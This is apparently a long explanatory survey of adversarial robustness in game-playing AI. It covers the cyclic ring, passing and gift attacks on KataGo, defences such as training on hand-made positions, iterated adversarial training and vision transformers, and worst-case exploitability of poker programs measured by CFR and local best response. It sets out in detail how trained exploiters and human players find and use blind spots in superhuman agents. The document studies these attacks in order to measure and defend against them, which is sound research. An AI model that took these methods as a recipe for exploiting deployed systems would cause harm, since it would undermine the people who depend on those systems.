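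The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that a strong player would consider dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The ring, caught between the inner and outer stones, gradually runs out of liberties, and the adversary captures all of it. In one game analysed by Pelrine, the team's Go expert, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary placed its bait around move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

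KataGo's value head typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. By then KataGo cannot recover, because the ring is so large that its loss decides the game. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily when the trap fails. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5.

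### What search can and cannot repair

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and picked out the last position in each where it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

The adversary had learned to set deeper traps for victims that search more. Pelrine took 25 games from each of two groups and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid a capture and the earliest point at which the capture was possible. The average was 6.4 moves in an earlier adversary's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with one million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

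The adversary gains little from searching further. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may have hurt. Its weakness is predicting KataGo's moves. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and in five of those it blundered from a winning position. In all five positions, it found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search, and in one or two, ten simulated visits were enough. The attack might therefore win more often than the table shows if it predicted KataGo better.

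### Why the network misjudges a ring

Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal calculations by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. The positions in each pair differ by one or two swapped or moved stones, which breaks the ring but barely affects the score, the safety of the groups or the best next move. KataGo nevertheless evaluates the two very differently. Each layer of the network has 256 channels, which are grids of numbers that correspond to points on the board. The two positions produce fairly similar numbers in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differ across the entire board.

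The same channels stand out when the original network is compared, on the same position, with a version that David Wu later trained on circular groups. Moving a stone in a ring that is already broken does not affect them. These results link the channels to rings, but they don't prove that the channels cause the blunder, because the team did not alter them to see whether KataGo's play improved. By other measures, the retrained network begins to diverge from the original at around layer 16, so the error may start earlier and just be easiest to see in layer 26.

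David Wu has suggested that KataGo might count the same liberties several times when a group forms a large ring, and so judge the group to be much safer than it is. KataGo's network is largely convolutional, which means that most layers combine information only from neighbouring points, so the network has to count a group's liberties step by step along the stones. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu compares this to walking along a group in every direction and counting liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the count goes round again. Wu estimates that this method works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so training does little to replace it.

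This explanation fits the evidence well, although nobody has traced the double counting itself. The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it builds rings. A couple of years before the attack, David Wu had also tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs built on the same principles, and found that both often misjudged circular groups. But nobody knew that an opponent could produce such groups at will and win with them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues could discover, no one had exploited the flaw.

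### Other programs and a human attacker

To test whether the attack worked on other programs, the team played the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These wins are significant because even the best human players almost never beat these programs, but the win rates are far below the 97% achieved against KataGo.

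One likely reason is that the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, while its opponents kept playing different moves. The adversary also depends on how the networks it trained against play. The passing adversary won almost every game against KataGo's latest network, but its win rate against an older, weaker version fell to about 22% as its training went on. Both versions played without search.

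Pelrine transferred the attack far more successfully. He learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then played it himself without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest available on the KGS Go server at the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking, which makes him a strong player but far too weak to beat these programs in a normal game.

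Other people have since used circular groups to beat three more top programs, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. These wins show that a program can have the flaw even if the trained adversary does poorly against it. The adversary had learned a way to carry out the idea against KataGo, but a person who understands the idea can adapt when an opponent plays an unexpected move. Testing a system only with an existing attack program could therefore make it seem safe when it is not.

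### Does strong play become transitive?

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic version by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the project's page *Human games* lists his wins over the passing version by more than 250 points. On the KGS server, the cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at a slight disadvantage there because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the attack transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

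The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle casts doubt on the argument of Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) that cycling is greatest among mediocre strategies and decreases towards perfect play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* represents the strategies in a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width.

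Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide part of the spinning top exists. Their proof uses players that begin by encoding identification numbers in the pattern of their stones. Each player then identifies its opponent and looks up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and the other resigns. Because the table can contain any results, it can contain cycles of any shape. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The researchers place these players in the middle of the top because none of them is trying to win.

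The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis, supported by experiments on nine games. The Go experiments used a 3-by-3 board and mostly standard search programs of varying strength. Records of human games are also consistent with it. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds that cycles on the chess site Lichess are most common at middling ratings and become rarer towards the top, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

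This evidence doesn't show how many weak strategies can beat one particular strong player. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given set of agents may find a very weak strategy that does so. The KataGo adversary is an example of such a strategy. They add that cycles may cause more problems for algorithms than for people.

The result does rule out the simplest form of their model, in which strategies fall into layers and everything in a higher layer beats everything below it. A looser version defines the levels using equilibria. The top level contains every strategy that an equilibrium would play with nonzero probability, and each lower level is found by repeating the calculation on the remaining strategies. If the only players were KataGo, a novice and the adversary, all three would be on the same level, because each beats one of the others and loses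 to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a stronger program that beat all three were added, it would be alone at the top. The apparent transitivity of strong play therefore depends on which players are in the sample, and researchers had not previously included an opponent like this one.

### Is Go a special case?

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If David Wu's explanation is right, the cyclic flaw comes from the way a particular kind of network counts liberties, and has no direct counterpart in poker or air combat. All the programs that people have beaten with rings rely on similar networks and training, so their defeats are not independent evidence. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against AlphaZero, which extends the finding to another system, but that system was also playing Go.

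The ring was not KataGo's only weakness. The same researchers also found the passing trick and, in the patched version, the standoffs. About 220 million steps into its training, before it settled on rings, the cyclic adversary used a different method to beat KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group, often not a ring, surrounded the group with stones that KataGo could have captured at once, and took it when its liberties ran out. An older version of KataGo, playing without search or the passing patch, lost every test game to an opponent that chose its moves at random. Most of these tricks fail if KataGo searches even a little, and only the cyclic attack is known to work against a large amount of search. But the variety of weaknesses makes it unlikely that the problem comes from a single unusual board pattern.

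The attack's need for access to KataGo is a more serious limit. To find the cyclic attack, the team needed a frozen copy of the program that it could query freely and play about a million times, along with a series of weaker versions to practise on. An attacker facing a secret system would normally have none of this. The method also takes a lot of computation because it relies on tree search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts it with MADRID, a faster technique that looks for situations in which an agent fails and doesn't require training an opponent.

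Pelrine, however, did not need access to the inner workings of JBXKata005, because he had learned the attack by playing against a related program that was publicly available. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do the same to a closed system by practising on an open one. This works better the more the two systems have in common. Keeping a system secret can hide weaknesses that only it has, but gives little protection against attacks on those it shares with a program anyone can download.

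## Three attempts to defend Go programs

David Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022, when researchers told him about the cyclic attack. In this attack, a weak opponent leads the program to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's repair, which trains KataGo on hand-made positions, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tested two defences of their own: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Retraining worked well against existing attackers, but the team could always train a new attacker that beat the defended program, usually with another ring.

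Robust systems should be easy to build for Go. The programs play far above human level, and their opponents can only make legal moves. A perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so a program need not give up strength to become robust. The goal was also clear, because a novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation.

### Three meanings of robustness

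Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if opponents cannot make it commit losing blunders that a human of ordinary skill would avoid. To make this precise, they imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to such a human. The program is not human-robust if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Because the observer chooses which decisions to hand over, the human doesn't have to know where the program is weak. The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to remove stones an attacker might use later.

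The second definition concerns the cost of an attack. Let $C(\alpha)$ be the computation needed to train an attacker $\alpha$ that uses no more computation per move than the victim $\pi$. The victim's training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the cost of the cheapest attacker that wins at least a fraction $1-p$ of its games:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha} \{\, C(\alpha) : \Pr(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\}$$

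Nobody can search all possible attackers, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on this number. If an attacker wins 91% of its games after using 6% of the victim's training compute, then $R_{0.09}$ is at most 6% of the victim's training compute, but an attack that uses less may exist. At the 50% level, the bound is never more than the victim's own training compute, because repeating that training produces an equally strong opponent.

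Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve when the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs much more search to beat a weak attacker than to beat its copy, searching more is a poor way to fix the weakness.

### Training on hand-made positions

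KataGo learns from games against itself, in which rings almost never occur. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of these games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The original attacker's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the later networks defended well against that attacker.

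Wang and colleagues then resumed training the original attacker, this time against a defended network from May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues continued the training from there. The table shows the cyclic attackers' win rates against successive versions of KataGo. The last column includes all the training an attacker inherited from earlier attackers.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute relative to KataGo's |
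|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | Not reported | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | Not reported | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues had estimated 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher figure for KataGo's own training.

Each row involves a different attacker, and some attackers are better than others, so the rise in win rates from May 2023 to May 2024 doesn't mean that the defence was making KataGo worse. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the attacker trained against that network. The weaker attacker always built nearly the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training had left fewer ways to attack, and that this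 attacker had settled on a narrow one that was hard to improve.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the new network. The attacker learned to make a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the run to save computation.

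Pelrine also learned the new cyclic attacks and played them by hand against the December 2023 network. He failed more than 20 times with the narrow attack before winning at 512 visits, according to the project's page *Positional adversarial training*. In the winning game, he disguised the final threat to the ring as a valuable capture elsewhere. The attack with the larger ring was much easier to learn, and he won with it on his third attempt, when KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

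### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting attacker won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate the network becomes superhuman. The attacker used 6% as much training compute as the network.

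The attack depends on the positional superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. Suppose White has a single stone in a small space inside Black's territory and adds a second stone beside it. Black captures both, and White could normally play back into the space and capture one black stone. But this would restore the board to the position before White added the second stone, so White must first play elsewhere. Black uses the extra turn to make a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

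White gains nothing from offering the two stones, even if the recapture is legal. In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and the attacker kept preparing the surrounding groups. At move 344, KataGo made the same kind of offer, but this one brought a large dead group back to life. It did the same on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost the game.

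KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves that those rules forbid. Wu's best guess is that the network generalizes too far from ordinary games, where this shape occurs but the order of moves usually makes it harmless. The choice of superko rule almost never changes the value of a position. A common alternative forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move as before, and would allow White's recapture. When Wu changed the rule setting in positions from the gift attack, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the right answer had changed.

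This mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo used a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. In those attempts he could build the right shapes, but KataGo did not give away the stones. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, the attacker lost all of its roughly 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

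Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the flaw was not new. The attacker still did poorly against many other versions of KataGo, probably because it had learned how to reach those positions only against the December network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on people to find and write down the positions that KataGo should study. Iterated adversarial training replaces them with an automated contest between a victim and an attacker. Tseng and colleagues began with the undefended KataGo of June 2022, which they call $v_0$, and the original cyclic attacker, $a_0$. Round $n$ had two steps:

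1. They trained the previous victim further to produce $v_n$. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, $a_{n-1}$, and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. They stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
2. They froze $v_n$ and continued training the attacker against it to produce $a_n$. They stopped when the attacker won most games against a victim with a chosen amount of search, or when it reached a limit on computation.

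With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and with at least 16 visits it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But the victims rarely won every game, even though these attackers play Go poorly. With very little search, the victims kept losing to attackers they had already trained against.

After nine rounds, the final attacker, $a_9$, won 59% of its games against $v_9$ at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the whole line of attackers took 26% as much computation as training the victim. All the attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and contents. The victims had to learn each variant largely anew, although the differences are slight to a human and the defence is the same. The defender has to capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker can capture the ring.

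Three of the earlier victims, $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$, seemed to resist the attackers trained against them, but $a_9$ later beat all three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. If the experiment had ended when one of these victims seemed to resist, it might have looked like a success.

An attacker that has faced every version of a defence has an unusual advantage, so the team also trained one that had never played $v_1$ to $v_8$. They started from the same early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker that they had used for the gift attack. The new attacker also learned to make rings, and it left many of its own stones open to immediate capture while doing so. It won 81% of its games against $v_9$ at 512 visits, and 13% when it did no search of its own. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to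 train $v_9$.

However, this attacker failed against deeper search, winning only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. Another attacker, which started from the finished version of the original, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when $v_9$ searched much more. By contrast, once the original attacker could beat the undefended KataGo at low visits, it quickly learned to beat it at high visits too.

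The training also made the defended program weaker in ordinary games. The undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against $v_9$ when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. This creates another cycle, in which the undefended KataGo beats the defended version, the defended version beats the original attacker, and the original attacker beats the undefended KataGo. Elo ratings based on ordinary games would rank the undefended program higher, even though it is easier to exploit.

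### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks, which KataGo and probably all the other beaten programs use, miscount the liberties of a ring. A vision transformer might avoid this mistake because a single layer can combine information from every part of the board.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch with a recipe close to KataGo's, using only games it played against itself. They estimated that it played at about the level of the best humans when using 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against Go professionals.

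The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of its games against this transformer at 512 visits, although it had never trained against one. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it could hardly have won those games by playing better Go. After further training, the attacker won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, and Pelrine beat it by hand with the same kind of attack.

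This shows that rings can fool a network without a convolutional design, but not that transformers are as easy to exploit as KataGo. The team trained its transformer for only 563 GPU-days, compared with almost 22,000 for the undefended KataGo, and the attacker had used more than four times as much computation as its victim. The attacker's extra training against the transformer alone took about 400 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a larger or better-trained transformer would do better. They also cite a concurrent study, which found that a convolutional network with added transformer layers evaluated a set of cyclic positions more accurately but still had the weakness.

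### Why the weakness keeps coming back

In the 2023 forum thread *Go has been un-solved*, Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples together explained most of the problem. The transformer result weakens the part of that explanation about convolutional networks. The shortage of examples has held up better as an explanation, and Wu has since developed it further.

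Go has a huge variety of capturing races, in which two or more groups each try to capture another before losing their own liberties. The outcome can depend on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, how large their eyes are and whether a fight over repetition is possible. Self-play produces enough ordinary races for the network to judge them well. Rings have the same complications and add others, because the ring can be large or small, the group inside it can be alive or dead, and the ring can contain a second ring. But rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over to them well enough.

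Wu gave Go Magic an example of a useful rule that fails on rings. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is normally false, meaning that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group that forms a ring can live with two eyes that look false, because its stones connect around the ring. Humans sometimes misjudge this shape too, but they usually understand it once somebody explains it, whereas the network seems to need many examples of each variation.

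On this account, chance largely determines which ring an attacker uses. Training rewards the attacker for winning, so once it finds one arrangement that works, training does little to make it search for others. Fixing a Go program's weakness to that arrangement leaves it vulnerable to many more, which fits the sequence of successful attacks on KataGo.

The nine-round experiment is a harder test of the idea that KataGo just needs more examples. The victims played almost a fifth of their games against attackers that specialised in rings, a far larger share than in Wu's training, and still lost to new rings. But those attackers all came from a single line, and each favoured a particular style. The victims may therefore have trained on only a few kinds of ring, and the experiment does not show whether a much more varied set would have been enough.

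Tseng and colleagues put more of the blame on self-play itself, which they suspect discourages exploration and gets stuck in local equilibria, as it had in the robot contests. This is compatible with Wu's account, since it would help explain why rings are so rare in the training games. The team suggests training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium, which might find such positions automatically. They did not test either approach.

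### Did the defences help?

All the defended programs failed by the human standard. An amateur can almost always capture the group inside a ring in time, or decline to give away two stones. Extra search helped a great deal against the gift attack and the fresh attacker, but the victims needed more search to beat the strongest cyclic attackers than to beat copies of themselves.

The defences' effect on the computation needed for an attack is less clear-cut. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, notes that finding new attacks took more computation than attacking the undefended KataGo. The nine-round experiment supports this for victims that search deeply. The original attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, while the line of attackers that ended with $a_9$ needed 7,337 to win 59% against its final victim. The defence helped much less at low visits.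 The fresh attacker passed a 60% win rate against $v_9$ at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended program.

An attacker who can build on earlier work may also need far less compute than these totals suggest. The extra training against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. Including everything that attacker inherited, the total was 9%. The smaller figure better describes the work needed to get past the latest repair, since the earlier attackers already existed.

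Attacks also became less reliable, which matters most if the attacker has only one chance. An attacker with a 27% win rate still has about a 96% chance of winning at least one of ten independent games.

The most encouraging result is that a program can learn to resist a known attack with relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and they call for faster ways to find varied ones. If Wu is right about the number of possible rings, that collection would have to be enormous unless networks also became better at generalizing from one ring to another. The defender could also keep learning during deployment, so that an attacker could no longer practise against a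 fixed victim.

### KataGo's robustness in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he expects that some large ring with the right combination of complications will still fool the network, and said that no one knows how to make a neural network reliably robust to such positions.

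The Go teacher Nate Morse gave a similar account in Lantz's *Go Lives*, an August 2026 interview. Morse said that the obvious ring attacks no longer work against KataGo, but that many other exploitable patterns probably exist, some of them harder for people to understand. He considers them uninteresting because developers can train each one away. That fairly describes what happened to the published attacks, but people who rely on a program can still be vulnerable to attacks its developers haven't seen.

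The interview followed a match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. Shin did not use an adversarial strategy, so the result provides little evidence about whether the old weakness remains.

KataGo has changed considerably since the tests. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. An April 2025 entry describes a setting that makes the search consider both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, which should help against the old passing trick. None of the release notes from August 2024 to May 2026 report a test against a newly trained attacker.

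In summer 2026, KataGo released strong transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, adopted them, and its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not report any test on rings. The earlier vision transformer lost to cyclic attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to assume the weakness is gone.

The latest full test that can be found is Tseng and colleagues' 2024 attack on KataGo's May 2024 network. KataGo had already begun releasing stronger, larger networks that month, but the team did not attack them because its modified software could not run them without further engineering work.

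## Measuring and limiting worst-case losses in poker

Nobody can compute how badly a Go program might lose, so its developers learn of a weakness only when an attacker finds one. In 2011, poker researchers computed exact worst-case losses for programs that play heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, by finding the best response to each program. For larger versions of poker they have to estimate the worst case, and the estimated losses have sometimes been far larger than the programs' competition results suggested.

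### Why a good player must randomise

In Go, both players see the whole position, so a perfect player never needs to randomise. A poker player holds cards that the opponent cannot see, and every bet reveals something about them. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents can fold whenever that player bets. Bluffing with weak cards prevents this only if the player does it at the right frequency.

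Kuhn poker, a toy game from 1950, is small enough that one can work out that frequency. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player bets one more chip or checks, which means declining to bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

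Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the equilibria of this game. In one of them, the first player always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack one third of the time. A second player who holds a queen and faces a bet is therefore up against a king three times out of four. Calling costs one chip and wins the three in the pot, so compared with folding it earns

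$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 3 - \tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 = 0$$

The second player gains nothing by calling more or less often. If the first player always bluffed with a jack, calling would earn one chip on average, and if the first player never bluffed, the second player could safely fold every queen. The second player must also randomise, calling with a queen one third of the time so that bluffing with a jack breaks even.

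### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Real poker has far too many situations to solve by hand in this way. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and others introduced in 2007. It plays a game against itself many times. For every action in every situation, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the policy it was using.

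A situation here is an information set $I$, which contains all the positions $h$ that the player cannot tell apart. For example, "I have a queen and my opponent has bet" covers two positions, one for each card the opponent may hold. On pass $t$, the counterfactual value of action $a$ is

$$v^t(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} p^t(h)\, u^t(h,a)$$

where $p^t(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, leaving out the player's own choices, and $u^t(h,a)$ is the expected payoff from taking action $a$ there and following the current policies afterwards. The regret for an action is its value minus the value of the current policy $\sigma^t$, and the method adds up these regrets over all passes:

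$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( v^t(I,a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(I,b)\, v^t(I,b) \Big)$$

The next policy plays each action in proportion to its positive total regret:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(I,b),\,0)}$$

If no action has positive regret, the policy chooses among them at random.

On the first pass, both players still make every choice with probability one half, and a player holding the queen may face a bet. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6 and the opponent bets half the time, so the opponent's jack and king each get a weight of 1/12. Counting the chip already in the pot, folding loses one chip in both cases, so its value is −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its value is 0. The current policy, which does each half the time, is worth −1/12, so calling has a regret of +1/12 and folding −1/12.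 On the second pass, the player with the queen always calls. Bluffing with a jack then loses two chips, while checking and folding loses only one, so the opponent's regret for bluffing falls on that pass. The two policies keep adjusting to each other, and their averages approach equilibrium.

In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average policy after $T$ passes of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of passes halves the bound. The constant grows with the size of the game. The guarantee does not cover the policy from the last pass, games with more than two players, or any game other than the one CFR was run on.

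That last condition matters most in practice. Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, and in 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved it, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of chips, has more than 10^160 decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016) explain in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that the best programs of the time solved a much smaller version, called an abstraction, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they treated each real bet as the most similar one in the abstraction. A program could therefore be close to equilibrium in the simplified game and still lose heavily in the real one.

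### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling devised a quick way to estimate how heavily a poker program can lose. Their method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against the program without seeing its cards, but can query how it would act with any of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. This is close to the gray-box access in the Go attacks. After each of the program's actions, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each hand. If the program raises with kings but rarely with sevens, a raise makes kings more likely.

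Local best response then compares its own options by assuming that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds $P$ chips and it considers betting $a$ more. If the program folds with probability $f$, and local best response wins with probability $w$ when the program calls, the bet is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\big(w(P+a) - (1-w)a\big)$$

A bet of 100 into a pot of 100 wins the bettor an average of 34 chips if the program folds 40% of the time and wins 70% of the hands it calls. Local best response plays legal poker, so the worst-case opponent would win at least as much as it does.

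Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. The table shows how much each program lost per hand, in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Options for local best response | Rounds in which it uses them | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
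|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes | All four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Two bet sizes | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Against its worst-case opponent, each of the four programs would lose more than four times as much. Yet in matches among the top three programs, the margins were less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot also beat Act1 in the competition, although Act1 was harder to exploit.

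Most of the loss came from grouping hands together. The two bet sizes in the third row, the size of the pot and all remaining chips, were almost always part of the programs' abstractions. The programs rarely had to match these bets to different ones, but they still lost heavily.

Another program distinguished every hand instead of grouping cards, but it considered only those two bet sizes. An exact best response limited to the same bets could win only 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. Local best response won 2,403 thousandths per hand once it could use other bet sizes, so solving the simplified game almost perfectly gave little protection in the full game.

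The test can underestimate how much a program can lose. When local best response was limited to the same program's two bet sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although a best response would have won 90. Local best response also did much worse against most of the programs when it could bet in all four rounds, because it bet too much too early and made opponents fold before they had put more money in.

### How Libratus repaired itself overnight

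In January 2017, Libratus became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus defeated four specialists over 120,000 hands. Before the match, it solved a simplified version of the game to produce what the paper calls a blueprint strategy, which was detailed for the early betting rounds and rough for the later ones.

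Libratus made up for the abstraction in two ways. When a hand reached the later rounds, it solved the rest of that hand again in finer detail. If the opponent made a bet missing from the abstraction, Libratus included that exact bet in the new calculation instead of treating it as a different one. Brown and Sandholm note that Libratus, unlike a chess program, could not solve this part of the hand in isolation. The right way to play one part of a poker hand depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere, so the new solution had to fit the blueprint.

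The other repair took place between sessions. The professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly, and Libratus used their bets to find its weaknesses. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm explains that after each day's play an algorithm analysed the holes the professionals had exploited, ranked them and patched them. It patched them by adding the missing bets to the blueprint and computing how to respond to them.

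This meant the professionals lost an attacker's usual advantage of playing against a fixed opponent. The repair was also broader than retraining KataGo on a particular attacker, because Libratus computed a near-equilibrium response to the new bet instead of learning to beat the people who had used it. But the professionals could reveal only the weaknesses they found, and four people playing for a few weeks search much less thoroughly than an attacker that can query a copy of the program. Libratus's win therefore doesn't show how much it would have lost to the best response to its strategy.

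### Training a best response

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, a rule of thumb that suits poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network that learns how good each situation is, so that their method, approximate best response, can work in other games. They freeze the agent under test and train an exploiter against it, much as AlphaZero trains against itself. On each turn, the exploiter uses the agent's policy to calculate the probability of every hidden state, samples a state and searches ahead from it. The search draws the agent's moves from the agent's own policy, as in the attack on KataGo.

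The researchers first tested the method on games small enough to calculate an exact best response. One was Leduc poker, which has six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings), two betting rounds and one shared card. Against Leduc players that ignore their cards, such as one that always calls, the exploiter won at least 98% of what an exact best response would win. In seven other small games, it played against policies that CFR had produced before fully solving the game, and won between 95% and 99.9% of what a best response could win.

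The method is less reliable in large games. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the exploiter won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This was more than local best response won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4,020 it won when Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two. Learning alone had therefore not matched a method that needed little computation and was tuned by people who knew poker. Each experiment also used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

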